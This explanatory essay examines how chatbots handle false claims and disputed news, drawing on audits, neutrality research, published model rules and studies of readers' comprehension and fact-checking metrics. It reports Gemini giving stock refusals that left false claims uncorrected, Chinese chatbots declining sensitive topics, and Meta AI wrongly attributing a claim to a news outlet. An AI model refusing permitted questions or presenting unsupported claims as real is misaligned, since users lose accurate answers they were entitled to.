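- its opening gave an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise
- it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point
- it reached the correct conclusion

The chatbots managed this about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

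The condition about the opening matters because readers may not get to the end. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI say that it could find no official confirmation. That is better than no warning, but by then a reader has seen five paragraphs that treat the story as real.

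NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though a page of search results passed if at least one relevant link didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's, which appeared for fewer than half of the questions, usually did not.

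Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. This is a fair point about how often people will meet these errors, but it has little bearing on how well chatbots handle a false story when someone asks about one.

All the questions were in English, and chatbots can do worse in other languages. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

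In these tests, rejecting the claim was nearly always the right response. A chatbot that confidently dismissed every claim would have scored well, so a good score is no evidence that a chatbot avoids presenting a false consensus on open questions.

### Who decides what is settled

Reporting the weight of evidence requires someone to judge where it lies, and that person may be wrong. In 2020, some American news outlets said the idea that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory had been debunked. In August 2021, the US intelligence agencies reported that they were divided over whether the virus had come from a laboratory or an infected animal. The outlets had treated an open question as settled. A chatbot that made such a mistake could do more harm than one newspaper, because the same model answers millions of people.

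Giving both sides equal space implies that the evidence supports them about equally, which is itself a judgement and often a wrong one. Treating every disputed question as open is also risky. For decades, tobacco companies presented the link between smoking and cancer as unproven, and reporters who gave them equal space helped them.

A chatbot seldom needs to make its own judgement about a dispute. It can report the conclusions of a systematic review, a scientific academy or a survey of specialists, with the date and the grounds. Readers can then check the judgement, and experts can challenge it. In 2020, for example, a chatbot could have said that many virologists thought a natural origin more likely for the virus that causes Covid-19, but that nobody had found the animal it came from. That would have been a fair account of the evidence at the time, and it would not have needed correcting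 a year later.

This doesn't remove judgement altogether, because someone still has to choose the experts. On the charge for older cars, a chatbot might consult lung specialists, economists or traffic engineers, and they may disagree. Naming the group at least lets readers see that a choice was made.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their chatbots

Chatbot companies have published their own rules for disputed subjects. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which aims for people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms where possible and generally not volunteer its political opinions. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request.

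Under the constitution, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This covers open factual questions and disagreements about values, but not settled questions. On politically sensitive topics, Claude should remain factually accurate.

Askell and colleagues say that Claude should never create a false impression through selective emphasis or misleading implication, even with technically true statements. False balance often misleads in this way. They also reject deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy, calling them "epistemic cowardice". A chatbot that replied "there are many views on traffic fumes and asthma" would break both rules.

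Companies that build products on Claude can turn off the default of balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for practising debates.

Treating viewpoints equally can conflict with being accurate. In an April 2026 update on elections, Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". But when viewpoints rest on factual claims, examining those claims with equal rigour can show that some are true and others false. A chatbot that examined the claims "fumes worsen asthma" and "fumes are harmless" equally carefully would have to say that the second is false.

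OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". According to NPR, the latest version tells the assistant to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support" and to rely on evidence from reliable sources. This instruction is close to Dunwoody's proposal. It works for the question of how fumes affect asthma, but it can't settle whether the charge is fair, because the two sides aren't divided over which position has more scientific support.

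The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included rules headed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users could override both rules, so they could still ask for a one-sided argument.

A model may not behave as its company's published rules intend, and Anthropic has also tried to measure how models behave. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic's automated test scored two Claude models as 95% even-handed, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The score depends partly on how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Anthropic was grading its own product, though it scored two competitors slightly higher.

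### Can an answer be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be free of political bias, because what counts as neutral depends on who is judging. Bias also enters through the text a model learns from, how its developers train it and how users interact with it. The researchers add that complete neutrality wouldn't always be desirable.

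The asthma story shows how hard it would be to describe a dispute fairly. A chatbot has to call the payment something, and "clean-air charge" favours one side while "car tax" favours the other. It has to mention either the children or the drivers first. Even "charge on older cars" leaves out that the cars are dirtier, which supporters would consider the reason for the charge.

Because neutrality can be a matter of degree, Fisher and colleagues suggest ways to approximate it. A model can decline to answer, avoid taking a side, present several reasonable views or be open about its own leanings. Society can also approximate neutrality by having models with different outlooks.

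Declining is the simplest of these options, but it gives the user no answer. In the conspiracy audit, Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, many of them political, and so left plainly false claims uncorrected. Refusals can also serve a government's interests. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026), Lin and Blachez report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

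Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a neutral model can still change people's minds. A model that never did might seem neutral, they point out, but it would have to hide the facts most likely to change the user's view. If one side has better arguments, they write, those arguments should persuade.

### Summaries that drift to the centre

Models might also approximate neutrality by moving everything towards the political centre, even when nobody asks them to. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 1,000 news articles from an existing collection, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. The models wrote short summaries under four different instructions: be faithful, be centrist, frame the story from the left, or frame it from the right. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled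 each summary as left, centre or right.

Gemini's labels for the faithful summaries matched the articles' original labels in only 38% to 44% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In most of the mismatches, Gemini had labelled the summary as centrist.

Much of this apparently strong drift may come from Gemini, the judge. The study also had all nine models, including Gemini, label a larger set of original articles. Gemini overused the "centre" label there too, and its agreement with the collection's labels works out at about 47%. Even summaries that preserved every article's slant might therefore have scored no higher. To measure drift properly, the researchers would have to compare Gemini's label for each summary with its label for the original article.

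The slanted summaries are better evidence, because the same judge easily recognised strong slant. When asked to write from a right-wing perspective, Grok 4 succeeded in 83% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61% and the four small open models in 7% to 17%. Nearly all the models did better from a left-wing perspective, with Grok succeeding in 95% of cases and Claude in 85%. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may push models towards the centre, but they didn't test this.

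Someone who asks for the strongest conservative argument against the charge could therefore get a weaker version from some models without being told. A drift that the user didn't ask for, like the one in the browser summaries, can also mislead.

The political centre is also a poor guide to what the evidence shows. If one party accepted that fumes worsen asthma and the other denied it, a position halfway between them would be wrong.

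### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues propose measuring fairness without a neutral judge, by asking people on both sides whether they approve of an answer. The best answer gets as much approval as possible from each side while keeping the two sides' approval about equal.

The researchers tested this on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they turned ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heavily charged, into prompts. Five models answered in their default style. GPT also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs.

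Each of 7,434 Americans rated one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it or how. Before rating an answer, they gave their own position on the issue. The table shows average approval, from 0 (strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strong agreement).

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
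| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These figures are scores on an agreement scale, not percentages of people. A score of 0.75 means "agree" and 0.5 is the middle of the scale, so 0.68 is somewhat weaker than "agree".

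The method selects an answer in two steps. The first step removes any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Although Grok's default answer treated the two sides almost equally, this step removes it because both sides preferred the balanced answer. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The one-sided answers pass the first step because no other answer scores higher with the side they favor, but their gaps exceed 0.25. The method selects the balanced answer, which has a gap of 0.01.

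The researchers made this selection separately for each issue, and the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer written entirely from its own perspective, even though it included the opposing side's views. Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's had almost no overall lean, but it pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others. Approval was lower when the prompt was politically charged, which matters because people who are angry about the news are unlikely to phrase their questions neutrally.

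The balanced answers came from one model and had a fixed format, so part of their success may be due to their length or structure. They also did worse on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided one. One participant disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

### Where approval is the right standard

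Approval from both sides works best for questions of values, because the people who disagree can best judge whether an answer represents their reasons properly. If opponents of the charge read the paragraph about their view and say it isn't their argument, the answer has failed, even if every sentence in it is true.

Someone still has to choose which sides to include, and Stray and colleagues suggest basing this on how many people hold each view. If the population is *n* people and an answer has room for *k* positions, it should include the position of any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. With 900 residents and three positions, a group of 300 would qualify. They also consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the stronger group's power. They reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, and that people often disagree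 about which side is more powerful.

On settled questions, the same standard can favor false balance. Suppose 300 of the 900 residents deny that traffic fumes worsen asthma, and so qualify as a side. The answer "Scientists agree that fumes worsen asthma" gets an approval of 0.9 from those who accept the science and 0.3 from those who deny it. "People disagree about whether fumes worsen asthma" gets 0.6 from both. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so both pass the first step. The second step then selects the answer with no gap in approval between the sides, even though it hides the scientific agreement.

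Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of values and acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth. They still expect the method to favour accurate answers, because people object to misleading arguments from their opponents, and they suspect that most disputes over facts are really about which sources to trust. They haven't tested either idea. Until someone does, it is safer to settle the facts first and use approval only to choose between accurate answers. For example, "Scientists agree that fumes worsen asthma, and here is how they found out" might annoy doubters less than "Only cranks deny that fumes worsen asthma", without being any less accurate.

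On open questions, which fall in between, supporters and opponents of the charge would be good at spotting omissions. Supporters would notice if the 12% fall were left out, and opponents would notice if the study from the other city were missing. But their approval wouldn't show how strong the evidence is. Both camps might accept a statement that the evidence is evenly balanced, even if one study were much larger and better than the other. To judge the strength of the evidence, a chatbot would do better to rely on researchers who have read both studies, including some who doubt that the charge works.

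## Whether readers understand or only feel that they do

Readers may misunderstand an explanation even when it is accurate, honest about uncertainty and fair to both sides of a dispute. They may also understand less of it than they think. Researchers therefore need to measure separately what readers can answer afterwards, how sure they feel, and whether they know when to ask someone better informed.

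Suppose someone reads a simple version of the invented asthma story. They can correctly say what happened to children's emergency visits after the city began charging for older cars, and they feel sure of their answer, with good reason. They may also feel just as sure that a charge would work in their own city. They can't know that from the story, and a specialist could explain why.

### Google's trial of simplified texts

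*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which Google measured comprehension and confidence in 4,563 adults, roughly ten times as many as in earlier studies of this kind. To make the texts, the researchers first instructed the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify a text while losing as little information as possible. Other Gemini models scored the results for readability and for errors, such as lost nuances and invented facts. Another model kept rewriting the instruction to raise the readability score minus the error score, and the researchers stopped it after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off.

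The 31 texts in the trial were excerpts from biomedical papers, contracts, news stories and other difficult material in six subject areas. Each participant read the texts from one area, and the researchers excluded people with a background in it. They randomly assigned participants to see the original texts, the simplified ones or both, and also randomized whether participants could look back at the texts while answering. Each text came with two questions, each with five possible answers.

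Among people who could look back at the text, readers of the simplified versions got 48.2% of the answers right, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). People who couldn't look back did worse with either version, but simplification helped them about as much.

Guessing alone would give a score of 20%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, readers of the originals knew about 30% of the answers ((44.3 − 20) ÷ 80), and readers of the simplified texts about 35%. So even with a simpler text in front of them, most people didn't know most of the answers. Some were probably rushing, because the survey paid them and they hadn't chosen the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story presumably wants to understand it and might gain more from a simpler text.

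Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Simplification raised confidence by 0.24 points. The table compares the subject areas.

| Subject area | Change in correct answers (percentage points) | Clear rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | +14.6 | Yes |
| Finance | +5.5 | Yes |
| Aerospace and computing | +3.8 | No |
| Law | +3.5 | Yes |
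| Biology, and literature and philosophy | about −2 | Yes, in both |

The figure in the last row is an estimate from the overall average. Given the results in the other four areas, that average would be well above 3.9 points unless readers of these ten texts did slightly worse with the simplified versions. The margin of error is wide, so simplification may have made no difference to their scores, but their confidence still rose. Guidroz and colleagues warn that a rise in confidence is a poor guide to comprehension.

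Even a large gain in correct answers doesn't guarantee that a simplified text is faithful. The biggest gain on any question, 38 points, came from a passage about a disease that combines emphysema with scarring of the lungs. The question asked what happens to the lungs, which the simplified text explained far more plainly. But that text also called the disease "a lung condition that's becoming more common", where the original said "increasingly recognized". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. A reader misled by this error would still have answered the question about the lungs correctly.

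### The easiness effect

Since 2012, the psychologists Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues have studied how easy texts affect laypeople. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) summarises an early experiment in which people read short arguments for medical claims, either full of technical terms or in familiar words. Those who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more and felt less need to consult an expert. The group later found the same pattern, called the easiness effect, with real articles from popular and specialist magazines.

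There are two likely reasons why readers of a simple text feel they understand more than they do. They may assume that the subject is as simple as the text. Or the ease of reading may make a statement feel familiar, and people tend to believe what feels familiar.

Scharrer and colleagues recruited 43 students in Germany for the 2021 study, all of whom firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two argued for claims that fitted this belief, such as that methane from human activity is a major cause, and two for claims that contradicted it, such as that solar cycles are a major cause. One text in each pair was easy and the other difficult. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

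| Rating after reading | Fits beliefs, easy | Fits beliefs, difficult | Contradicts beliefs, easy | Contradicts beliefs, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

When the claim fitted the students' beliefs, easy wording raised the author's credibility by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. The other three differences were between 0.5 and 0.6. When the claim contradicted their beliefs, all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. (One passage of the paper reports the wish for an expert the wrong way round, but the table and the discussion agree.)

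Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording influences people only when they already lean towards the claim. But they also asked the students how far they agreed with each claim before reading, and the changes in agreement are less clear-cut. When students had rejected a claim, an easy text supporting it raised their agreement from 2.63 to 3.16, while a difficult one barely changed it. The study had 43 students, too few to settle the matter.

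The students seldom seemed aware of the effect. When they explained their judgement, more than a third mentioned the wording of the difficult texts, but at most 14% mentioned the wording of the easy ones. A chatbot that tailors its answers to a reader's politics could easily produce the combination that influenced these students most, a simple text that the reader already agrees with.

The effect also occurs with video. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated videos about four psychology studies, each narrated with either the scientific abstract or a plain-language summary. Students found the plain versions easier to understand, by 0.67 standard deviations, and more trustworthy, by about 0.6. They also felt better able to judge whether the study was right, by about 0.3.

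But the plain versions didn't clearly make students feel more ready to make a decision without reading further or asking an expert. The difference was about 0.16, which could be chance. The students were also no less inclined to look for more information, such as the full paper.

Before the summaries, 77 of the students watched a video of four and a half minutes that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it. It had no measurable effect on any of the ratings. Salzmann and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that warnings about a particular claim do somewhat better:

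| Warning to readers | Result |
|---|---|
| The claim is controversial | Less agreement and less trust in their own decision, but no greater wish for an expert |
| The topic is complex | A partly weaker easiness effect |
| Fact-checkers dispute the text | Less agreement and a greater wish for an expert, but easy texts still persuaded more than difficult ones |

Higher ratings of trust don't by themselves show that readers overrate their abilities. Scharrer and colleagues argue that they do, because the easy and difficult texts cover equally complex science, which takes an expert to judge. That goes a little too far, since readers who can follow an argument may notice a gap they would miss if they were stuck on the vocabulary. To find out whether easy texts make people overconfident, researchers would have to give them sound and unsound arguments and count how often they told the two apart.

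### Nguyen's argument about clarity

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, offers a reason to worry about the feeling of understanding even when people use it sensibly. The argument has four premises:

1. People have too little time and attention to get to the bottom of most questions, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough.
2. They often use the feeling of clarity for this. They keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once a matter feels clear.
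3. People can have this feeling without understanding the matter. To be certain that they understood it, they would have to carry out the long investigation they were trying to avoid.
4. Other people can produce the feeling deliberately. Someone who understands a subject can connect its facts, classify new cases and explain it to others, so an account that makes all this seem easy will feel like understanding.

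A very clear account can lead people to stop investigating before they find its flaws. People who don't care whether their account is true have an advantage, because they can shape it purely to feel clear. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain everything with one story, and official rankings that reduce something complicated to a single number.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Nguyen presents as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The easiness experiments give it mixed support. In the climate study, easy wording reduced how much students wanted to rely on an expert by about one point on a seven-point scale, but only for claims that fit their existing views. The students who watched plain-language videos were no less willing to look further.

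Nguyen points out that surroundings can exploit people's weaknesses without anyone intending it, just as an excellent pastry shop makes it harder to eat healthily. A chatbot that writes clear answers because users like them could have a similar effect.

Nguyen does not think it foolish to trust what feels clear. Psychologists have calculated that the ease of taking in a statement is a good guide to its truth when most statements people encounter are true, and a better guide as the share of true statements rises. If a chatbot is usually right, people who accept its clear answers will usually be right too, but its occasional wrong answers are just as clear. People also need to discover their mistakes before they can learn to be more careful. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges will see the bridge fall, but someone who misunderstands why a court blocked a law may never find out.

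Obscure writing harms laypeople's judgement too. Google's participants answered fewer questions correctly after reading the original texts. In the climate study, reading a difficult text lowered students' agreement with well-founded claims from 5.30 to 4.79. Obscure writing can also lead readers to trust a text more than they should. Salzmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a text more credible if it had references and details of methods, though other experiments showed the reverse.

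A news explanation can describe an uncertain matter in clear words. "Nobody knows yet whether the charge was the reason" is as easy to read as "The charge cut visits by 12%", but it leaves the question open, so a reader who wonders about the cause knows there is more to find out. The danger Nguyen describes therefore comes from making the matter seem settled, which plain wording doesn't have to do. Hoeg (2023) argues in *In defence of obfuscation* that a precise writer sometimes has to reproduce the obscurity and uncertainty of reality in the language itself. That may be true of some philosophy and literature, but a news explanation doesn't need obscure language to convey uncertainty.

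### Learning from a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot about the news might otherwise have searched the web and read several pages. Melumad and Yun (2025) compared chatbots with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*). Participants usually researched a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then wrote advice for a friend (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*).

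The chatbot users wrote shorter and more generic advice. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Adding links to the chatbot's answer didn't remove the difference. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four of roughly 800 people clicked any links.

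The chatbot users also said that they had learned less. They did not overestimate how much they knew, so these experiments don't support the idea that chatbots create an illusion of understanding. The experiments may also exaggerate the gap in knowledge, because people who felt less involved in the task may have known things that they didn't bother to write down.

Research on students is more favourable to chatbots on average. *The calculator analogy* reports that four 2025 reviews, each pooling many studies, linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in learning, with important caveats. But students' feelings can also differ from their results. In a study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater engagement and then did worse on a test than those who studied in the usual way.

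*Learning Through Dialogue*, by Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), is the study that most closely resembles asking a chatbot about the news. They analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed political issues, such as crime or air quality, with a chatbot that drew on supplied news articles. Participants answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence before and after each conversation.

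People's confidence grew more when explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's text. Gains in knowledge had no direct link to that share, but more explanation went with smaller gains indirectly, through how much reasoning and doubt people expressed in their own messages. The researchers take this indirect link as a sign that explanations help people learn by engaging them, even though the link was negative. Longer conversations went with greater gains in knowledge only among people who reflected more in their messages or felt more able to understand politics.

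Furniturewala and colleagues caution against treating these associations as causal. For instance, the chatbot may have explained more to people who were struggling. Even so, the study is a reason not to judge explanations by how confident people feel after a conversation.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A chatbot might help people judge its answers by giving reasons to doubt them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and had to say which were correct. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

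| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

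Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with arguments for the answer and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. By this definition, one-sided arguments slightly reduced false trust, although Palod and colleagues say it increased. One-sided arguments did increase the number of wrong answers people accepted.

The groups were small and each judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be chance. The idea deserves a larger trial, preferably with news. Participants also called the one-sided arguments helpful more often than the two-sided ones (83% compared with 72%). A company that relied on such ratings might pick the kind of explanation that leads people to accept more wrong answers.

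In the asthma story, a chatbot could say that the timing of the drop suggests the charge worked, but that the mild winter and the study in the other city are reasons for doubt. Giving reasons on both sides suits an open question, but on a settled one, such as whether traffic fumes worsen asthma, a paragraph of arguments against the answer would be false balance.

Doubts about an answer are useful only if people act on them, for example by checking it elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. A browser extension recorded which other sources the participants visited. They were free to consult any source, but many still accepted wrong answers.

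Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. Checking everything is safe but slow, and few people will keep it up when they read the news. Knowing which answers need checking would help them more. Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style.

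### When greater confidence is a harm

Readers who understand more have reason to feel more confident, and those struggling with a difficult text may start out less confident than they should be. But greater confidence does harm when it grows faster than comprehension, or when it extends from what the text says to questions the text can't answer.

By this standard, people who read Google's simplified biomedical texts were probably at least partly justified in feeling more confident, because they also answered many more questions correctly. Readers of the biology and literature texts didn't have this justification, if their scores really didn't improve. The trial can't show whether confidence rose more than comprehension, because it measured confidence on a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident" and comprehension as a percentage.

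Researchers could solve this by asking readers how likely each of their answers is to be right. That would test the readers' calibration in the same way as a chatbot's. The confidence figures below are invented to show two possible results:

| Version | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 50% | 6 points |
| Simplified, first possibility | 48% | 54% | 6 points |
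| Simplified, second possibility | 48% | 65% | 17 points |

In the first possibility, readers know more and judge their own understanding as accurately as before. In the second, they know more but overestimate their understanding by nearly three times as much as before. That might still be acceptable for someone who only wants to follow the news, but not for someone about to vote on the charge or change a child's treatment.

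The questions should include one that the text leaves open. For the asthma story, it could be "Did the charge cause the fall?", with "We can't tell from this study" among the possible answers. If a simplified version raised the score on every other question but led more readers to answer "yes" to this one, the average score could rise even though more readers had misunderstood what the study showed.

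To find out whether readers know when to ask for help, researchers have to watch what they do. They could give readers a series of decisions, only some of which the text equips them to make, and let them give up a little of their payment to consult a specialist. Simplification would have worked if readers asked for less help only with the decisions they could now make themselves. If they also asked for less help with decisions they still couldn't make, it would have done harm, even though they understood more of the text.

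## Checking an explanation against its sources

No company can test every answer on readers before a user sees it, so most checks compare the text of an answer with its source. Language models now do much of this comparison.

### Claim by claim

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable, which means that the source neither confirms it nor rules it out.
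4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Suppose a chatbot sums up the invented asthma story like this: "Traffic fumes worsen asthma. A charge on older cars cut children's emergency visits by 12%, and every study so far agrees."

| Claim | What the story says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fumes worsen asthma. | Scientists agree that they do. | Supported |
| Visits fell by 12%. | Visits fell from 50 to 44 per 10,000 children. | Supported |
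| The charge caused the fall. | The study was observational. | Unverifiable |
| Every study agrees. | A study in another city found no clear change. | Contradicted |

Two of the four claims have support, so the score is 50%.

The procedure became widely known through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the answers against Wikipedia. For an answer *y* and a source *C*, the score is

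*f*(*y*) = claims in *y* that *C* supports ÷ all claims in *y*

A system's overall score is the average over only the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so the researchers didn't simply count sentences. Links were no substitute for checking, since Perplexity cited sources for 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones.

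Min and colleagues say the score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because those come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but news often doesn't meet them.

Later versions keep the basic procedure. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version with the same three assumptions. The versions differ in how finely they split a text. Claimify, the method presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), extracted 12,533 claims from about 6,500 sentences, while another method extracted 29,036 from the same number of sentences. In their study of browser summaries, Xia and colleagues left sentences whole and only rewrote them so that each made sense by itself.

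How an explanation is split into claims can change its score a great deal. "The charge cut visits by 12%" scores 0% if it is checked as one unsupported sentence. It scores 75% if it is split into four claims, three of which are supported: "the city introduced a charge", "visits fell", "the fall was 12%" and "the charge caused the fall". Scores are therefore comparable only if the explanations were split in the same way.

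Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. If the checker turns "the charge may have cut visits" into "the charge cut visits", it will attribute its own error to the chatbot. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed, because splitting can make checks more accurate but also adds noise. None of the work it covers offers a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

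### A perfect score for a misleading summary

Suppose the chatbot writes: "Traffic fumes worsen asthma. Children's emergency visits for asthma fell by 12% after a city began charging older cars. Some residents think the charge is unfair to people on low incomes."

The story supports all three claims, so the score is 100%. But most readers will conclude that the charge worked, because the explanation omits the wide interval, the limits of the study and the result from the other city.

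Min and colleagues give a real example of the same weakness. A biography of Mary I of England correctly said that she had been excluded from the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but it never explained how she got back into the line and became queen.

Finding such gaps takes a second measure, which starts from the source:

- **Share supported** = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
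- **Share covered** = claims in the source that the answer includes ÷ all claims in the source

The asthma story makes six claims. The summary includes three of them and no others, so the story supports 100% of the summary's claims, and the summary covers 50% of the story's. Researchers call the first measure precision and the second recall.

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A chatbot that only writes "Visits fell" gets 100% for support, and one that copies out the whole article gets 100% for coverage. A short answer has to leave something out, so whether low coverage is a fault depends on what is missing, but a plain count gives the doubt about the cause the same weight as the residents' argument.

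Weights can correct this. The weights below are invented and assume a reader who wants to know whether the charge worked. The alternative summary reads: "Visits fell by 12% after one city began charging older cars, but the study could not rule out other causes. A study in another city found no clear change."

| Claim in the story | Weight | First summary | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes worsen asthma | 1 | Yes | No |
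| Visits fell by 12% | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The interval is 2% to 22% | 2 | No | No |
| The study was observational and covered one city | 3 | No | Yes |
| Another city saw no clear change | 2 | No | Yes |
| Residents disagree about fairness | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Share covered, unweighted** | | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| **Share covered, weighted** | | 5 of 12 (42%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

For someone who asks why residents are angry, the last claim would need the largest weight.

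Someone has to choose the weights. In one established method, several people summarise the same text, and each claim's weight is the number of summaries that include it. This works well for the main events of a story. But if every summary leaves out that a study was observational, that fact gets a weight of zero. For news, it makes more sense to weight each claim by how much a reader's conclusion would change without it.

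Even with good weights, minor claims can make up for a missing major one. If the first summary added the interval, its weighted coverage would rise to 58%, but readers would still not know that the cause is in doubt. Evaluators can prevent this by making some claims compulsory. For instance, an answer that mentions the fall would fail unless it also mentioned the doubt about its cause.

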